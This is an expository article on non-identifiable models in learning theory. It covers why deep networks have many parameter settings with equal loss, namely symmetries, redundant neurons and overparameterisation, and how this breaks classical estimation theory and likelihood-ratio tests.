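# Non-identifiable models and deep networks: many parameter settings with the same loss, and what this means for learning theory

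## What it means for a model not to be identifiable

In statistics, a model is identifiable when different parameter values always give different predictions. If two or more values give the same predictions, the model is non-identifiable, and no amount of data can determine which value is the true one. Statisticians and econometricians have mostly treated this as a defect to repair. Deep neural networks, which are used in current language and image recognition systems, are highly non-identifiable. A network passes its input through layers of simple units called neurons, and its parameters are mainly the numerical weights on the connections between them. A large network may have billions of weights, and a huge number of weight settings fit the training data equally well. This matters for learning theory, the mathematical study of when a model fitted to a sample will also do well on new data,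 because much of that theory was developed for models with a single best setting.

### Models, losses and minimisers

A parametric model is a family of functions f_θ, one for each value of θ, a list of numbers of fixed length. Linear regression with one input and no intercept is the family f(x) = wx, with the single parameter w. Statisticians usually add a noise distribution to the function, so that each θ gives a probability distribution over outputs.

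A loss function measures how far a prediction is from the right answer. The squared loss, a standard choice for numerical outputs, is half the square of the difference. The population loss is the average loss over everything the data source could produce, weighted by probability, and the training loss is the average over the training examples. Practitioners want a low population loss but can compute only the training loss. A model generalises to the extent that its success on the training examples carries over to the whole distribution.

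The minimiser set is the set of all parameter settings with the lowest loss. For one-input linear regression it has a single member, unless the input is always zero. For larger models, Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, treat fitting n training examples with m parameters as solving n equations in m unknowns. When m exceeds n, exact solutions typically exist and form a curved surface of dimension m − n. These solutions, called interpolating parameters, fit every training example exactly. Liu and colleagues point out that models with billions of parameters often train on so much data that there are about as many equations as unknowns, so an exact fit may not exist.

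### Identifiability and its weaker forms

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, define a model as identifiable if θ = θ′ whenever θ and θ′ give the same distribution. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of more than two dozen uses of the term in econometrics, asks whether we would know θ if we knew the whole population that the data come from. In the regression y = θx + e, with e uncorrelated with x, we would, because θ equals E(xy)/E(x²) and the population fixes both averages. More data makes estimates less noisy, but it cannot make a non-identifiable model identifiable.

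This is global identifiability. Local identifiability requires only that no other setting in some small neighbourhood of θ gives the same predictions. For example, the model f(x) = a²x is locally but not globally identifiable at a = 3, because a = −3 gives the same function but no other value close to 3 does. Lewbel notes that local identifiability may be enough in practice, for instance when economic theory fixes the sign of a coefficient.

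A third version of identifiability allows for known symmetries, which are changes of parameters that leave the model's function unchanged. A parameter is identifiable up to symmetry when these symmetries account for every other setting that gives the same function. For example, econometricians sometimes model an average outcome as g(βx), where the curve g is unknown. Doubling β and stretching g to compensate changes nothing, so β is "identified up to scale", and they usually fix its size by convention. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) applies the idea to networks, where the allowed symmetries are reordering neurons and rescaling the weights on either side of a neuron. Econometricians also work with set identification, in which even data on the whole population would narrow a parameter only to a range of values.

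Statisticians have had good reasons to want the strict version. Lewbel argues that identification logically comes before estimation, because without it there can be no consistent estimator, one that converges on the true value as the data grow. That defeats the purpose of a study meant to learn the parameter itself, as when an economist wants the effect of price on demand. Roeder and colleagues give the more practical reason that if a network's internal representations were identifiable, two training runs would arrive at interchangeable ones, and engineers could reuse them with confidence. Identifiability matters much less to someone who only wants predictions.

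### A two-parameter example: f(x) = abx

The smallest model that shows the trouble has two parameters in series. The input x is multiplied by a and the result by b, which makes the model a "deep" network with one neuron and no nonlinearity. Suppose that the average of x² is 1 and that the data follow y = x plus independent noise, so the true slope is 1. The population loss is then a constant due to the noise, which no model can remove, plus an excess loss of

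½(ab − 1)².

The excess is zero exactly when ab = 1. The minimisers form a hyperbola with two branches, one through (1, 1) and one through (−1, −1). Unlimited data would determine the slope ab but could not single out one point (a, b) on this curve.

Multiplying a by any nonzero number c and dividing b by c leaves the product ab unchanged, and this symmetry carries any point of the hyperbola to any other. So at slope 1 the model is identifiable up to symmetry. At slope 0 it is not, because the settings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) all compute the zero function and no rescaling turns one of them into another. Even in this simple model, then, symmetry explains all the duplicates only at nonzero slopes. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives the general form of the symmetry for two-layer linear networks, with an invertible matrix in place of c.

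The minimiser set is also not convex. A set is convex when the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it, and the minimisers of a convex loss always form a convex set. Here (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are both optimal, but at their midpoint, (0, 0), the model predicts zero for every input and the excess loss is ½. A single branch is not convex either. The points (2, ½) and (½, 2) lie on the same branch, but at their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), ab is 1.5625 and the excess loss is about 0.16.

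The loss is not convex even close to a single solution. The points (t, 1/t) and (1/t, t) are both solutions, but their midpoint has excess loss (t − 1/t)⁴/32, which is positive for every positive t other than 1. Both points approach (1, 1) as t approaches 1, so the loss is not convex in any neighbourhood of (1, 1). Liu and colleagues make the same argument for over-parameterised models in general, concluding that convexity fails arbitrarily close to a minimum unless the surface of solutions is flat. Models with fewer parameters than constraints typically have a convex region around each isolated minimum, so the classical analysis of fitting works for them at least locally.

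### The Fisher information matrix

Non-identifiability leaves a trace in a quantity that statisticians compute anyway. The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly a model's predictions respond to each direction of movement in parameter space. When the outputs carry Gaussian noise of variance 1, it is

I(θ) = E[∇f ∇fᵀ],

where ∇f is the list of derivatives of the output with respect to each parameter and E averages over inputs. For a direction v, the number vᵀI(θ)v is the mean squared rate at which the output changes as the parameters move along v. If it is zero, a small step along v has no first-order effect on any prediction.

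For f(x) = abx the derivatives are bx and ax. If the average of x² is 1, the matrix has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²). Its determinant is a²b² − (ab)² = 0 everywhere, so it never has full rank. The matrix is zero only at (0, 0), which is not a minimiser, so its rank is exactly 1 at every minimiser. The direction without effect is (a, −b), which runs along the hyperbola. In the direction (b, a), across the hyperbola, the strength of the response is a² + b². This is 2 at (1, 1), 4.25 at (2, ½) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), although all three settings compute the same function. The steepness around a solution therefore depends on the parameters as well as the function.

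*Identification in Parametric Models* (Rothenberg, 1971) proved that, under weak regularity conditions, a parameter is locally identifiable exactly when this matrix is invertible. One condition, according to a set of notes on the article headed *Rothenberg (1971)*, is that the matrix has constant rank in some region around the point. The model f(x) = a³x violates this condition at a = 0. Different values of a always give different functions, but the information is 9a⁴, so the rank drops from 1 to 0 there and the theorem does not apply. Conversely, f(x) = a²x has positive information at a = 3 even though a = −3 gives the same function. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) calls a model singular if it is not identifiable or its Fisher information matrix is not positive definite everywhere, and regular otherwise.

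Singularity can also help a model learn. *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2025) considers smooth models with an invertible information matrix and a stronger form of global identifiability, in which nearby functions must have nearby parameters. For any such model, under mild further conditions, the paper constructs data in which y depends on x but the best fit under squared loss is a constant, even with unlimited data. For example, the best-fitting logistic curve is constant when the probability of the outcome varies slightly around ½ in a way that is the same for x and −x. The best-fitting feedforward network, by contrast, beats the constant whenever there is some relationship to learn. This is also true of the logistic curve once it has an adjustable height and offset, which turn it into a one-neuron network. They also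 make it non-identifiable, since its original parameters have no effect when the height is zero.

Chatterjee and Sudijono conclude that non-identifiability distinguishes networks from other smooth models. Their theorems support a weaker claim, that a model must lack some identifiability to learn something from every dataset. This condition is not sufficient. For example, the model f(x) = abx is non-identifiable, but if x is symmetric around zero and y = x² − 1, its best fit is the constant zero.

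### Function-level, distribution-level and sample-level multiplicity

Two parameter settings can give the same predictions on all possible data, on a particular distribution, or on a subset of the data. Zhao and colleagues list these options when they define symmetry, and they give three kinds of multiplicity.

- Function-level: the settings agree on every input. In f(x) = abx, both (2, ½) and (½, 2) compute f(x) = x.
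- Distribution-level: the settings agree on every input that the data source produces and may differ elsewhere. In f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, if the two inputs are always equal in the data, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) agree on all of it and disagree on the input (1, 0).
- Sample-level: the settings agree on the training examples and may differ on new draws from the same source. In f(x) = abx + cx², with the single training example x = 1, y = 1, both x and x² fit exactly, and they predict 2 and 4 at x = 2.

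Parameter settings that compute the same function give the same predictions, and so the same training loss and population loss, but their existence limits what one can say about the weights. Rügamer's *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) shows that uncertainty about the weights can persist in the Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over parameters after seeing the data, even when no uncertainty about the function remains. For f(x) = abx, unlimited data would put all the probability on the hyperbola of settings with the correct product ab, but how it spreads along the hyperbola would depend on the assumptions made before seeing any data.

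Networks that compute the same function can also differ in their internal activity. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) compares networks by tabulating how similarly the hidden neurons respond to each pair of inputs. Networks with spare neurons could compute exactly the same function and still have nearly uncorrelated tables. This is a concern for anyone who infers a network's computation from its internal activity, but not for someone who uses only its outputs.

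Distribution-level multiplicity is harmless while new inputs resemble the old ones, but it can matter a great deal when they don't. Theiss and colleagues also give a small example of this kind of multiplicity. They trained two-neuron networks from random starting points on XOR, the task of deciding whether exactly one of two binary inputs is on. The networks reached six distinct solutions, in two families that compute different functions. XOR has only four possible inputs, and both families handle all four correctly, so they disagree only on inputs outside the task.

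With sample-level multiplicity, minimisers can make different predictions on ordinary new data, as x and x² do above. This is the kind of multiplicity that matters for generalisation, because models with zero training loss can have either low or high population loss. Much of the argument over why networks generalise is about how much of their multiplicity is at the function level and how much is at the sample level. If nearly all of it were at the function level, the choice among minimisers would hardly matter, but if a large part is at the sample level, we need to explain why training ends at minimisers with low population loss.

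### The puzzle

Classical statistics assumes that a model has a unique best parameter. Estimates gather around it as the sample grows, with errors that follow a bell curve, and the number of parameters measures the model's complexity. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, point out that neural networks violate this assumption. Their optimal parameters form a set with singularities, such as points where branches cross, so the standard inference does not carry over. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) describes the well-studied classical guarantees on prediction error as vacuous for networks, meaning that they permit errors so large that they rule nothing out, and attributes this to singularity. That explanation is disputed. Networks generalise well despite having no unique best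 parameter and often having more than enough parameters to fit their training data in ways that would predict badly, so the guarantees fail because of limits in the theory.

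## Why neural networks have many parameter settings with the same loss

Neural networks have many parameter settings with the same loss for three reasons. First, the architecture has symmetries, so reordering or rescaling neurons changes the weights without changing the function. Second, some neurons may be redundant, and their weights can then change without any effect. Third, a network may have more parameters than its training examples can determine. Symmetries and redundant neurons mostly give function-level multiplicity, where different weights compute the same function. Surplus parameters give sample-level multiplicity, where the functions agree on the training examples but may differ on other inputs. In a network with 11,301 parameters and 1,000 training examples, surplus parameters can account for about 98% of the dimensions of the set of exact solutions.

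### Symmetries

A network with one hidden layer computes f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ holds the weights into the hidden neurons, W₂ holds the weights out of them, and σ is the activation function, which is nonlinear and which each neuron applies to its input. Neurons usually also add a constant, called a bias, but the formulas below omit it because it transforms in the same way as the incoming weights.

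Zhao and colleagues give a rule that covers most cases. Suppose that transforming the input of σ by a matrix g has the same effect as transforming its output by a matrix ρ(g), so that σ(gz) = ρ(g)σ(z). Then replacing W₁ with gW₁ and W₂ with W₂ρ(g)⁻¹ leaves f unchanged, because the two factors cancel. The model f(x) = abx has no activation function, so any nonzero number can play the part of g. Nonlinear activations allow fewer transformations, and some components of modern networks add others:

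- Permutation: when every neuron in a layer has the same activation function, σ(Pz) = Pσ(z) for any reordering P. The change is (W₁, W₂) → (PW₁, W₂P⁻¹).
- Positive rescaling: the ReLU activation, max(0, z), satisfies max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z) for every c > 0. The change is (W₁, W₂) → (DW₁, W₂D⁻¹), where D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, one for each hidden neuron.
- Sign flips: since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), a tanh network allows (W₁, W₂) → (SW₁, W₂S), where S is diagonal with entries 1 or −1.
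- Change of basis in attention: transformers, the architecture of current language models, contain attention heads that compute softmax(XW_Q(XW_K)ᵀ/√d)XW_V from an input X. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. The scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through W_QW_Kᵀ, so for any invertible d × d matrix g the change (W_Q, W_K) → (W_Qg⁻¹, W_Kgᵀ) has no effect.
- Scale invariance under normalisation: batch normalisation subtracts the mean of a neuron's input over a batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation, BN(z) = (z − mean(z))/sd(z). Therefore BN(cWx) = BN(Wx) for every c > 0, and no other layer has to compensate.

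A deep network has these symmetries at every hidden layer. For ReLU networks, the rescalings combine into W_l → D_lW_lD_{l−1}⁻¹ and b_l → D_lb_l, where b_l is the bias vector of layer l and D is the identity for the input and output layers.

Permutations and sign flips are discrete. In a layer of h neurons, permutations can turn one solution into h! separate copies and sign flips can turn it into 2^h, but neither adds dimensions to the minimiser set. Rescalings and changes of basis are continuous, so they turn each solution into a curved surface of equivalent solutions. This surface can have many dimensions, but still few compared with the whole parameter space. In an attention layer with 12 heads of width 64 and input vectors of length 768, each head has 64² = 4,096 dimensions of freedom between W_Q and W_K, and as many again between W_V and the matrix that reads the head's output. That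 makes 98,304 dimensions in a layer with about 2.36 million weights, or roughly 4%.

### Redundant neurons

If all of a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the loss. Similarly, if a neuron always outputs zero, its outgoing weights can take any value. A ReLU neuron in the first hidden layer with nonzero incoming weights is on for half of all possible inputs, so even if it is off for all the data, it may turn on for unusual inputs. In later layers, a neuron can be off for every possible input. It receives the outputs of other ReLU neurons, which are never negative, so it never turns on if its bias and incoming weights are all negative. Small changes to its weights leave it off, so they don't change the loss.

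Two neurons with the same incoming weights w are also redundant. Together they contribute (a₁ + a₂)σ(w·x) to the output, so only the sum of their outgoing weights a₁ and a₂ matters. If that sum is zero, the neurons cancel, and their shared w can change without affecting the loss.

Zhao and colleagues report a proof by Şimşek and colleagues (2021) that adding one spare neuron to each layer joins all the permuted copies of a minimal tanh network into a single connected set. To swap neurons A and B using a spare neuron S, whose outgoing weight is zero, we first change S's incoming weights until they match A's, then shift A's outgoing weight to S. A is now spare, so it can take over from B in the same way, and B can then take over from S. This swaps A and B while keeping the network's function the same throughout.

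ReLU networks have a subtler redundancy, because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z. Reversing the signs of a neuron's incoming weights therefore changes its output only by a linear function, and several such changes can cancel. The following identity holds for all inputs:

max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂) = max(0, −x₁) + max(0, −x₂) + max(0, x₁ + x₂).

Each side of the identity is a network with three hidden neurons. All three are necessary, since the function has kinks along three different lines, and no reordering or positive rescaling turns one network into the other. Zhao and colleagues cite a theorem that two-layer ReLU networks have only those two symmetries unless two neurons have kinks on the same line. The identity shows that the theorem needs a further condition.

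Theiss and colleagues give an exact test for whether two networks with one hidden layer, possibly of different widths, are related by function-preserving moves. They write max(0, z) as |z|/2 + z/2 and group the neurons by the line or plane where they switch on. For each group, they multiply each neuron's outgoing weight by the length of its incoming weight vector (including the bias) and add up the results. They also add up the leftover linear and constant terms of the whole network. The moves connect the two networks exactly when all these totals match. In the example above, both networks have the same total for each of the three lines, and the linear terms sum to zero in both.

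### When the function determines the weights

In tanh networks, symmetry and redundancy almost fully explain why different parameter settings compute the same function. Sussmann proved in 1992 that the function of a tanh network with one hidden layer and one output determines its weights up to permutations and sign flips, provided that every neuron contributes something and no two neurons could merge into one. Such a network with h hidden neurons has exactly h!·2^h equivalent settings. Fefferman extended the result to deeper tanh networks in 1994. According to Grillo and Montúfar, the function determines the architecture as well as the weights under Fefferman's conditions.

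ReLU networks are harder to analyse, but some properties of individual neurons can be recovered from the function, which is piecewise linear. With one input and one hidden layer, f(x) = Σ a_j max(0, w_jx + b_j), and neuron j produces a kink at x = −b_j/w_j, where the slope jumps by a_j|w_j|. Someone who could query the function anywhere could find both the position of the kink and the size of the jump. Because of the rescaling symmetry, the jump gives only the product a_j|w_j|, not a_j and w_j separately.

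When a network has several inputs, the kinks of a first-layer neuron lie on a hyperplane, w·x + b = 0, whose perpendicular gives the direction of w. The kinks of a second-layer neuron form a surface that bends wherever it crosses a first-layer hyperplane, because the neuron's input changes slope there. So if two kink surfaces cross and one of them bends, that one belongs to the later layer. How much it bends depends on the weight between the two neurons. In principle, one can use these bends to sort the neurons into layers and then recover the weights layer by layer.

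Rolnick and Kording turned this into a reconstruction method in 2020. It requires that the kink surfaces of every pair of neurons in adjacent layers cross, and that the kinks stay visible in the network's output. A later layer can hide a kink if all of its neurons are off at that point, since the output is then constant nearby. Grillo and Montúfar point out that the method by itself rules out a second setting that meets the same conditions, up to sign reversals in the last hidden layer like those in the three-neuron example, but not one that violates the conditions.

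Phuong and Lampert, also in 2020, proved a stronger form of uniqueness for networks whose layers never get wider from input to output and whose input and hidden layers have at least two neurons. Each of these architectures has an open set of parameter settings that are identifiable among generic settings, meaning those without exact coincidences among the weights. Almost all settings are generic.

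The theorem of Grillo and Montúfar covers every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two, and it allows no exceptions among competing settings. Each such architecture has an open set of parameters that are identifiable up to permutation and positive rescaling. The proof has three steps:

1. They build a network layer by layer so that the required kink surfaces cross and remain visible. Small changes to the weights don't destroy these properties, so they hold on an open set.
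2. They show that any other generic setting with the same function must have the same properties, because the arrangement of kinks depends only on the function. The reconstruction method then applies to both settings and gives the same weights.
3. They exclude non-generic competitors by counting dimensions. Non-generic settings produce a lower-dimensional family of functions, so most functions from the open set are not in it.

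Coincidences among the weights can let different networks compute the same function. For example, min(0, max(x₂ − x₁ + 1, −x₂)) has kinks along three rays that meet at a point. Grillo and Montúfar give three networks that compute this function, and in each a different ray comes from the first layer.

An open set has positive volume, but that volume may be tiny. The claim in their paper's title that most ReLU networks "admit" identifiable parameters is about architectures, not about most weight settings. They list the size of the identifiable set as an open problem. The nearest thing to an answer comes from experiments by Grigsby and colleagues (2023), summarised by Zhao and colleagues, in which the estimated probability that a network has no hidden symmetry rises with the width of the input and the layers and falls with depth.

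The theorem also gives the functional dimension, the number of independent directions in which small parameter changes alter the function. Formally, this is the maximum rank, over parameter settings and finite lists of inputs, of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs on those inputs with respect to the parameters. For the ReLU architectures in the theorem, it equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, so the one rescaling per hidden neuron accounts for the whole difference. The rank can be lower at a particular setting. For f(x) = abx, it is 1 at (a, b) = (1, 0) and 0 at (0, 0), although both settings compute the zero function.

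Grillo and Montúfar show that deep ReLU networks with no removable neurons are not always identifiable up to permutation and rescaling, even for generic weights, so Sussmann's theorem does not carry over to them. Suppose two neurons in the last hidden layer have only positive incoming weights and biases. Their inputs are outputs of earlier ReLUs and so are never negative, which means both neurons are always active and behave as linear units. Together they compute a matrix product VW, where W holds their incoming weights and biases and V holds their outgoing weights. Replacing W with MW and V with VM⁻¹ leaves this product unchanged, and both neurons stay active if the 2 × 2 matrix M is close enough to the identity to keep the entries of W positive. M has four free parameters, two of which correspond to rescaling the neurons, while the other two give an additional symmetry.

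Most networks with the two always-on neurons have no smaller equivalent, because they produce a family of functions only two dimensions short of the maximum, while removing any hidden neuron from the architecture lowers the functional dimension by at least three. The construction needs at least two hidden layers, at least two outputs and at least four neurons in the last hidden layer, so it does not cover networks with a single output.

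### More parameters than training constraints

The identifiability theorems assume that we know the function on every input, or at least on a whole region. Training supplies its values at only finitely many points, which may leave most of the function undetermined. By Liu and colleagues' count, n examples leave an (m − n)-dimensional set of exact solutions in a model with m parameters. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) gives an earlier and more precise version of this result. It applies to networks with one output, more parameters than training examples, and distinct training inputs, provided the output depends smoothly on the parameters, as it does when the activation functions are smooth. Then, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the training labels, the set of parameter settings that fit the labels exactly is either empty or a smooth surface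 of dimension m − n.

The proof uses a map H from the parameters θ to the n training errors, so the interpolating parameters are the solutions of H(θ) = 0. If the Jacobian of H has rank n at every solution, each example removes one dimension and the solutions form a smooth surface. By Sard's theorem, the set of values of H at which this condition fails has zero volume, so a tiny shift in the labels is enough to avoid it.

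Both qualifications in the theorem matter, even in tiny models. If we train f(x) = abx on the single example x = 1, y = 0, the solutions satisfy ab = 0 and form two lines that cross at the origin, so the solution set is not smooth there. If the label is 0.001 instead, the solutions form a smooth hyperbola. The solution set can also be empty. The model f(x) = (a² + b²)x has two parameters but cannot fit the single example x = 1, y = −1.

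For activations that are zero for negative inputs and increasing for positive ones, Cooper proves that exact solutions exist if the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples. The construction projects the inputs onto a line, sorts them, and places one neuron's threshold just before each example. The first neuron is on for every example, the second for all but the first, and so on. This gives a triangular system of equations for the outgoing weights, which always has a solution. Real networks are rarely this wide. In *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), Cooper expects exact solutions to exist at much smaller widths, but does not prove it.

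The ReLU function is not smooth at zero, so Cooper's theorem does not apply directly to ReLU networks, but a local version holds. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2022) show in *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* that almost every parameter setting has a neighbourhood in which no neuron switches on or off for any training example. In that neighbourhood, each output is a sum of products of weights along paths through the network, and so is smooth in the weights. The interpolating parameters therefore locally form a surface of dimension m − n wherever the Jacobian on the training inputs has rank n.

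### A count for a network with 11,301 parameters

Take a ReLU network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and one output.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters into the first hidden layer | 10 × 100 + 100 | 1,100 |
| Parameters into the second hidden layer | 100 × 100 + 100 | 10,100 |
| Parameters into the output | 100 + 1 | 101 |
| All parameters | 1,100 + 10,100 + 101 | 11,301 |
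| Rescaling dimensions | 100 + 100 | 200 |
| Functional dimension | 11,301 − 200 | 11,101 |
| Reorderings of hidden neurons | (100!)² | about 10^316 |

Reorderings do not explain the whole multiplicity, because they only copy solutions and add nothing to the dimension of the solution set. The view that most of the multiplicity is relabelling starts from their large number, and work based on this view uses reorderings to shrink covering numbers and to align separately trained networks.

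If the network fits 1,000 training examples exactly and the Jacobian has full rank at the solution, the interpolating parameters near it form a set of dimension 11,301 − 1,000 = 10,301. Cooper's existence result does not guarantee that an exact fit exists, because the last hidden layer has only 100 neurons. At a setting with the full functional dimension, 200 of these dimensions are rescalings, which leave the function unchanged, and the other 10,101 change it somewhere away from the training data. The model f(x) = abx + cx², trained on x = 1, y = 1, is a small example. Its solutions satisfy ab + c = 1 and form a two-dimensional surface. At a solution where a and b are not both zero, one direction along the surface rescales a and b, and the other changes ab and c by opposite amounts, which changes the function but keeps f(1) = 1.

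Redundant neurons add flat directions that leave the network's function unchanged. If a second-layer neuron is off for every input, small changes to its 101 incoming parameters and its outgoing weight don't affect the function. One of these 102 dimensions was already counted as a rescaling, so each dead neuron adds 101. Ten dead neurons would raise the number of flat directions that leave the function unchanged from 200 to 1,210, out of 10,301 in total. About half of the second layer would have to be dead before such directions were the majority.

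Training may well lead to such points. In *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024) measure the rank of the Jacobian on a given batch of inputs. They prove that permutations and positive rescalings don't affect this rank, and they find in experiments that it falls during training. A trained network may therefore sit at an unusual point of the solution set, where the count above is only a guide, because the dimension formula no longer applies if the rank on the training inputs drops below 1,000. This is partly why some theorists treat degenerate points as a measure of a model's complexity.

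More data shrinks the solution set. In this network, 11,101 sufficiently varied examples could in principle leave only the 200 rescaling dimensions, and the weights would then be locally identifiable up to symmetry. A 2022 paper by Bona-Pellissier and colleagues gives rank tests that check whether a given sample does this. The tests are useful in security, where both an attacker who queries a network and the network's owner want to know whether the answers already determine its weights.

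In the limiting case of the population loss, a whole distribution of inputs usually imposes more constraints than a finite set of parameters can satisfy, so only symmetry and redundancy remain as reasons for many settings to have the same loss. *In almost all shallow analytic neural network optimization landscapes…* (Benning and Dereich, 2025) confirms this for networks with one hidden layer and a very smooth activation such as tanh. In almost all regression problems, every local minimum of the population loss without redundant neurons is isolated, and the loss is strongly convex around it. Minima with redundant neurons are never isolated. "Almost all" refers to target functions drawn at random from a very broad family. This excludes the special case in which a smaller network could compute the target exactly, where the best settings of a larger network do have redundant neurons.

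The figure of 10,101 dimensions shows that the training examples leave much undetermined, but it does not measure how much the predictions differ. In the miniature model, the solutions x and x² predict 2 and 4 at x = 2, but 1.1 and 1.21 at x = 1.1. If new inputs usually fall close to the training examples, a large family of exact solutions could still make nearly the same predictions on them.

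## Statistical estimation without a unique best parameter

When many parameter settings compute the best function, more data can still bring the estimated function closer to the true one, but it cannot identify one true setting. Classical statistics derives its standard errors, significance tests and model-selection penalties from how the parameter estimates behave, so these tools fail for a network with more neurons than the true function needs, even if the network predicts well.

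### The classical result

A maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ is the parameter setting that makes the observed data most probable. With Gaussian noise it is the least-squares fit. If θ₀ is the true setting and n is the number of examples, the classical theorem is that θ̂ approaches θ₀ and

√n(θ̂ − θ₀) → N(0, I(θ₀)⁻¹).

The error multiplied by √n becomes Gaussian, with covariance equal to the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. The error therefore shrinks like 1/√n, and it is smallest in the parameter directions that change the predictions most. The proof has four steps, and all but the third need a unique, non-degenerate optimum.

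1. The average log-likelihood approaches its expected value, which peaks at θ₀, so θ̂ approaches θ₀. If a whole set of settings shares the peak, θ̂ only approaches the set.
2. The derivative of the log-likelihood is zero at θ̂. Expanding it around θ₀ shows that the derivative at θ₀ is approximately n·I(θ₀)(θ̂ − θ₀). This approximation requires θ̂ to be close to one particular θ₀.
3. The derivative at θ₀ is a sum of n independent terms, so after division by √n it becomes Gaussian with covariance I(θ₀). This is true at every optimal setting.
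4. Multiplying by I(θ₀)⁻¹ gives the distribution of the error. This requires the matrix to have an inverse.

In the model f(x) = abx with true slope 1 and noise of variance 1, the Fisher information matrix for a and b has no inverse, but the slope ab can still be estimated with a standard error of 1/√n, or 0.1 for 100 examples. Classical theory applies to the product ab but not to a and b separately.

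Reorderings and sign flips of hidden neurons do little harm by themselves, because the theorem holds around each isolated copy of the optimum. For networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation, *Asymptotic law of likelihood ratio for multilayer perceptron models* (Rynkiewicz, 2010) attributes the difficulty to redundant neurons. If the network has exactly as many hidden neurons as the true function requires, the information matrix is invertible and the usual theory applies. If it has more, the optimal settings form a continuous set and the matrix is singular.

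### What the data can still determine

If the parameters stay in a bounded region, the estimate approaches the minimiser set, though sometimes slowly. Suppose the true slope in f(x) = abx is 0, so that the minimisers are the two axes of the (a, b) plane. With 10,000 examples, the estimated slope might be 0.01. One of the best-fitting settings is a = b = 0.1, at a distance of 0.1 from the nearest axis. In general, with n examples, the error in the slope is about n^(−1/2), but the distance from the estimated parameters to the minimiser set can be about n^(−1/4).

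The estimated function can converge at the usual rate even when the network has redundant neurons. Rynkiewicz (2013) proves this in *Asymptotics for Regression Models Under Loss of Identifiability* for networks with one hidden layer, bounded weights and a smooth, bounded activation such as tanh. If such a network fits a sample of size n at least as well as the true function f₀, its root-mean-square difference from f₀ over inputs is of order 1/√n.

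The proof uses the normalised difference (f − f₀)/‖f − f₀‖ rather than parameters, where ‖·‖ is the root-mean-square size. This ratio is the direction in which f departs from f₀, so it is the same for all parameter settings that compute f. The theorem assumes a unique best function. It holds for a fixed network as n grows, so it doesn't cover networks with more parameters than examples.

### Why likelihood-ratio tests fail

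Suppose we fit y = a·tanh(bx) + noise, where the noise has variance 1, to test whether y depends on x. The null hypothesis is a = 0. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the logarithm of the ratio between the highest likelihood under the full model and the likelihood under the null. Under classical theory, it has a chi-square distribution when the null is true. With one degree of freedom, it exceeds 3.84 in 5% of datasets where there is no effect, so 3.84 is the usual threshold.

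For a fixed b, this is correct. The model is then a linear regression on the known feature tanh(bx), and the statistic is U(b)², where

U(b) = Σ yᵢ tanh(bxᵢ) / √(Σ tanh²(bxᵢ)).

If a = 0, U(b) is a standard normal variable for every nonzero b. But when we also estimate b, the statistic becomes the maximum of U(b)² over all b. When a = 0, b has no effect on the model, so its estimate is whichever value best matches the noise.

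The false-positive rate depends on how many different directions this choice offers. With 100 independent directions, the chance that the test statistic stays below 3.84 in all of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the test finds a nonexistent effect about 99% of the time. Keeping the rate at 5% would require a threshold of about 12. The rate rises much less in the one-neuron model above, because tanh(bx) only changes from nearly a straight line to nearly a step at zero as b grows. For Gaussian inputs, these two shapes have a correlation of 0.8, and the false-positive rate is roughly 8 or 9%.

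Neurons with adjustable thresholds offer many more directions. Fukumizu (2003), in *Likelihood ratio of unidentifiable models and multilayer neural networks*, studied tanh networks with one input, one hidden layer and unrestricted weights. If the network has at least one redundant neuron, the probability that the likelihood ratio statistic exceeds any fixed bound approaches 1 as the sample grows. This happens because a very steep neuron, combined with the output bias, can produce a function that is nonzero only for inputs below some cut-off. Moving the cut-off far enough into the tail gives a function nearly uncorrelated with the first. For example, the functions that are nonzero on the lowest 1% and the lowest 0.01% of inputs have a correlation of only about 0.1.

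Two redundant neurons can form a bump on any chosen interval as the difference of two steep steps, and bumps on separate intervals are uncorrelated. The number of usable bumps, m, can grow as a small power of the sample size n. The largest of m independent standard normal variables is about √(2 log m), so its square grows in proportion to log n. Fukumizu proves that the gain in log-likelihood is then at least a constant times log n, with a probability that does not vanish as n grows.

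Bounded weights prevent this divergence, because neurons can no longer become arbitrarily steep. Rynkiewicz shows that the reduction in the sum of squared errors then converges to

σ² · max W(d)²,

where σ² is the noise variance, d ranges over the directions in which the network can depart from the true function, and W(d) is a standard normal variable for each d. This limit is finite, but it is usually larger than a chi-square variable. Its distribution depends on the true function, the inputs and the bound on the weights, so no general table of thresholds exists.

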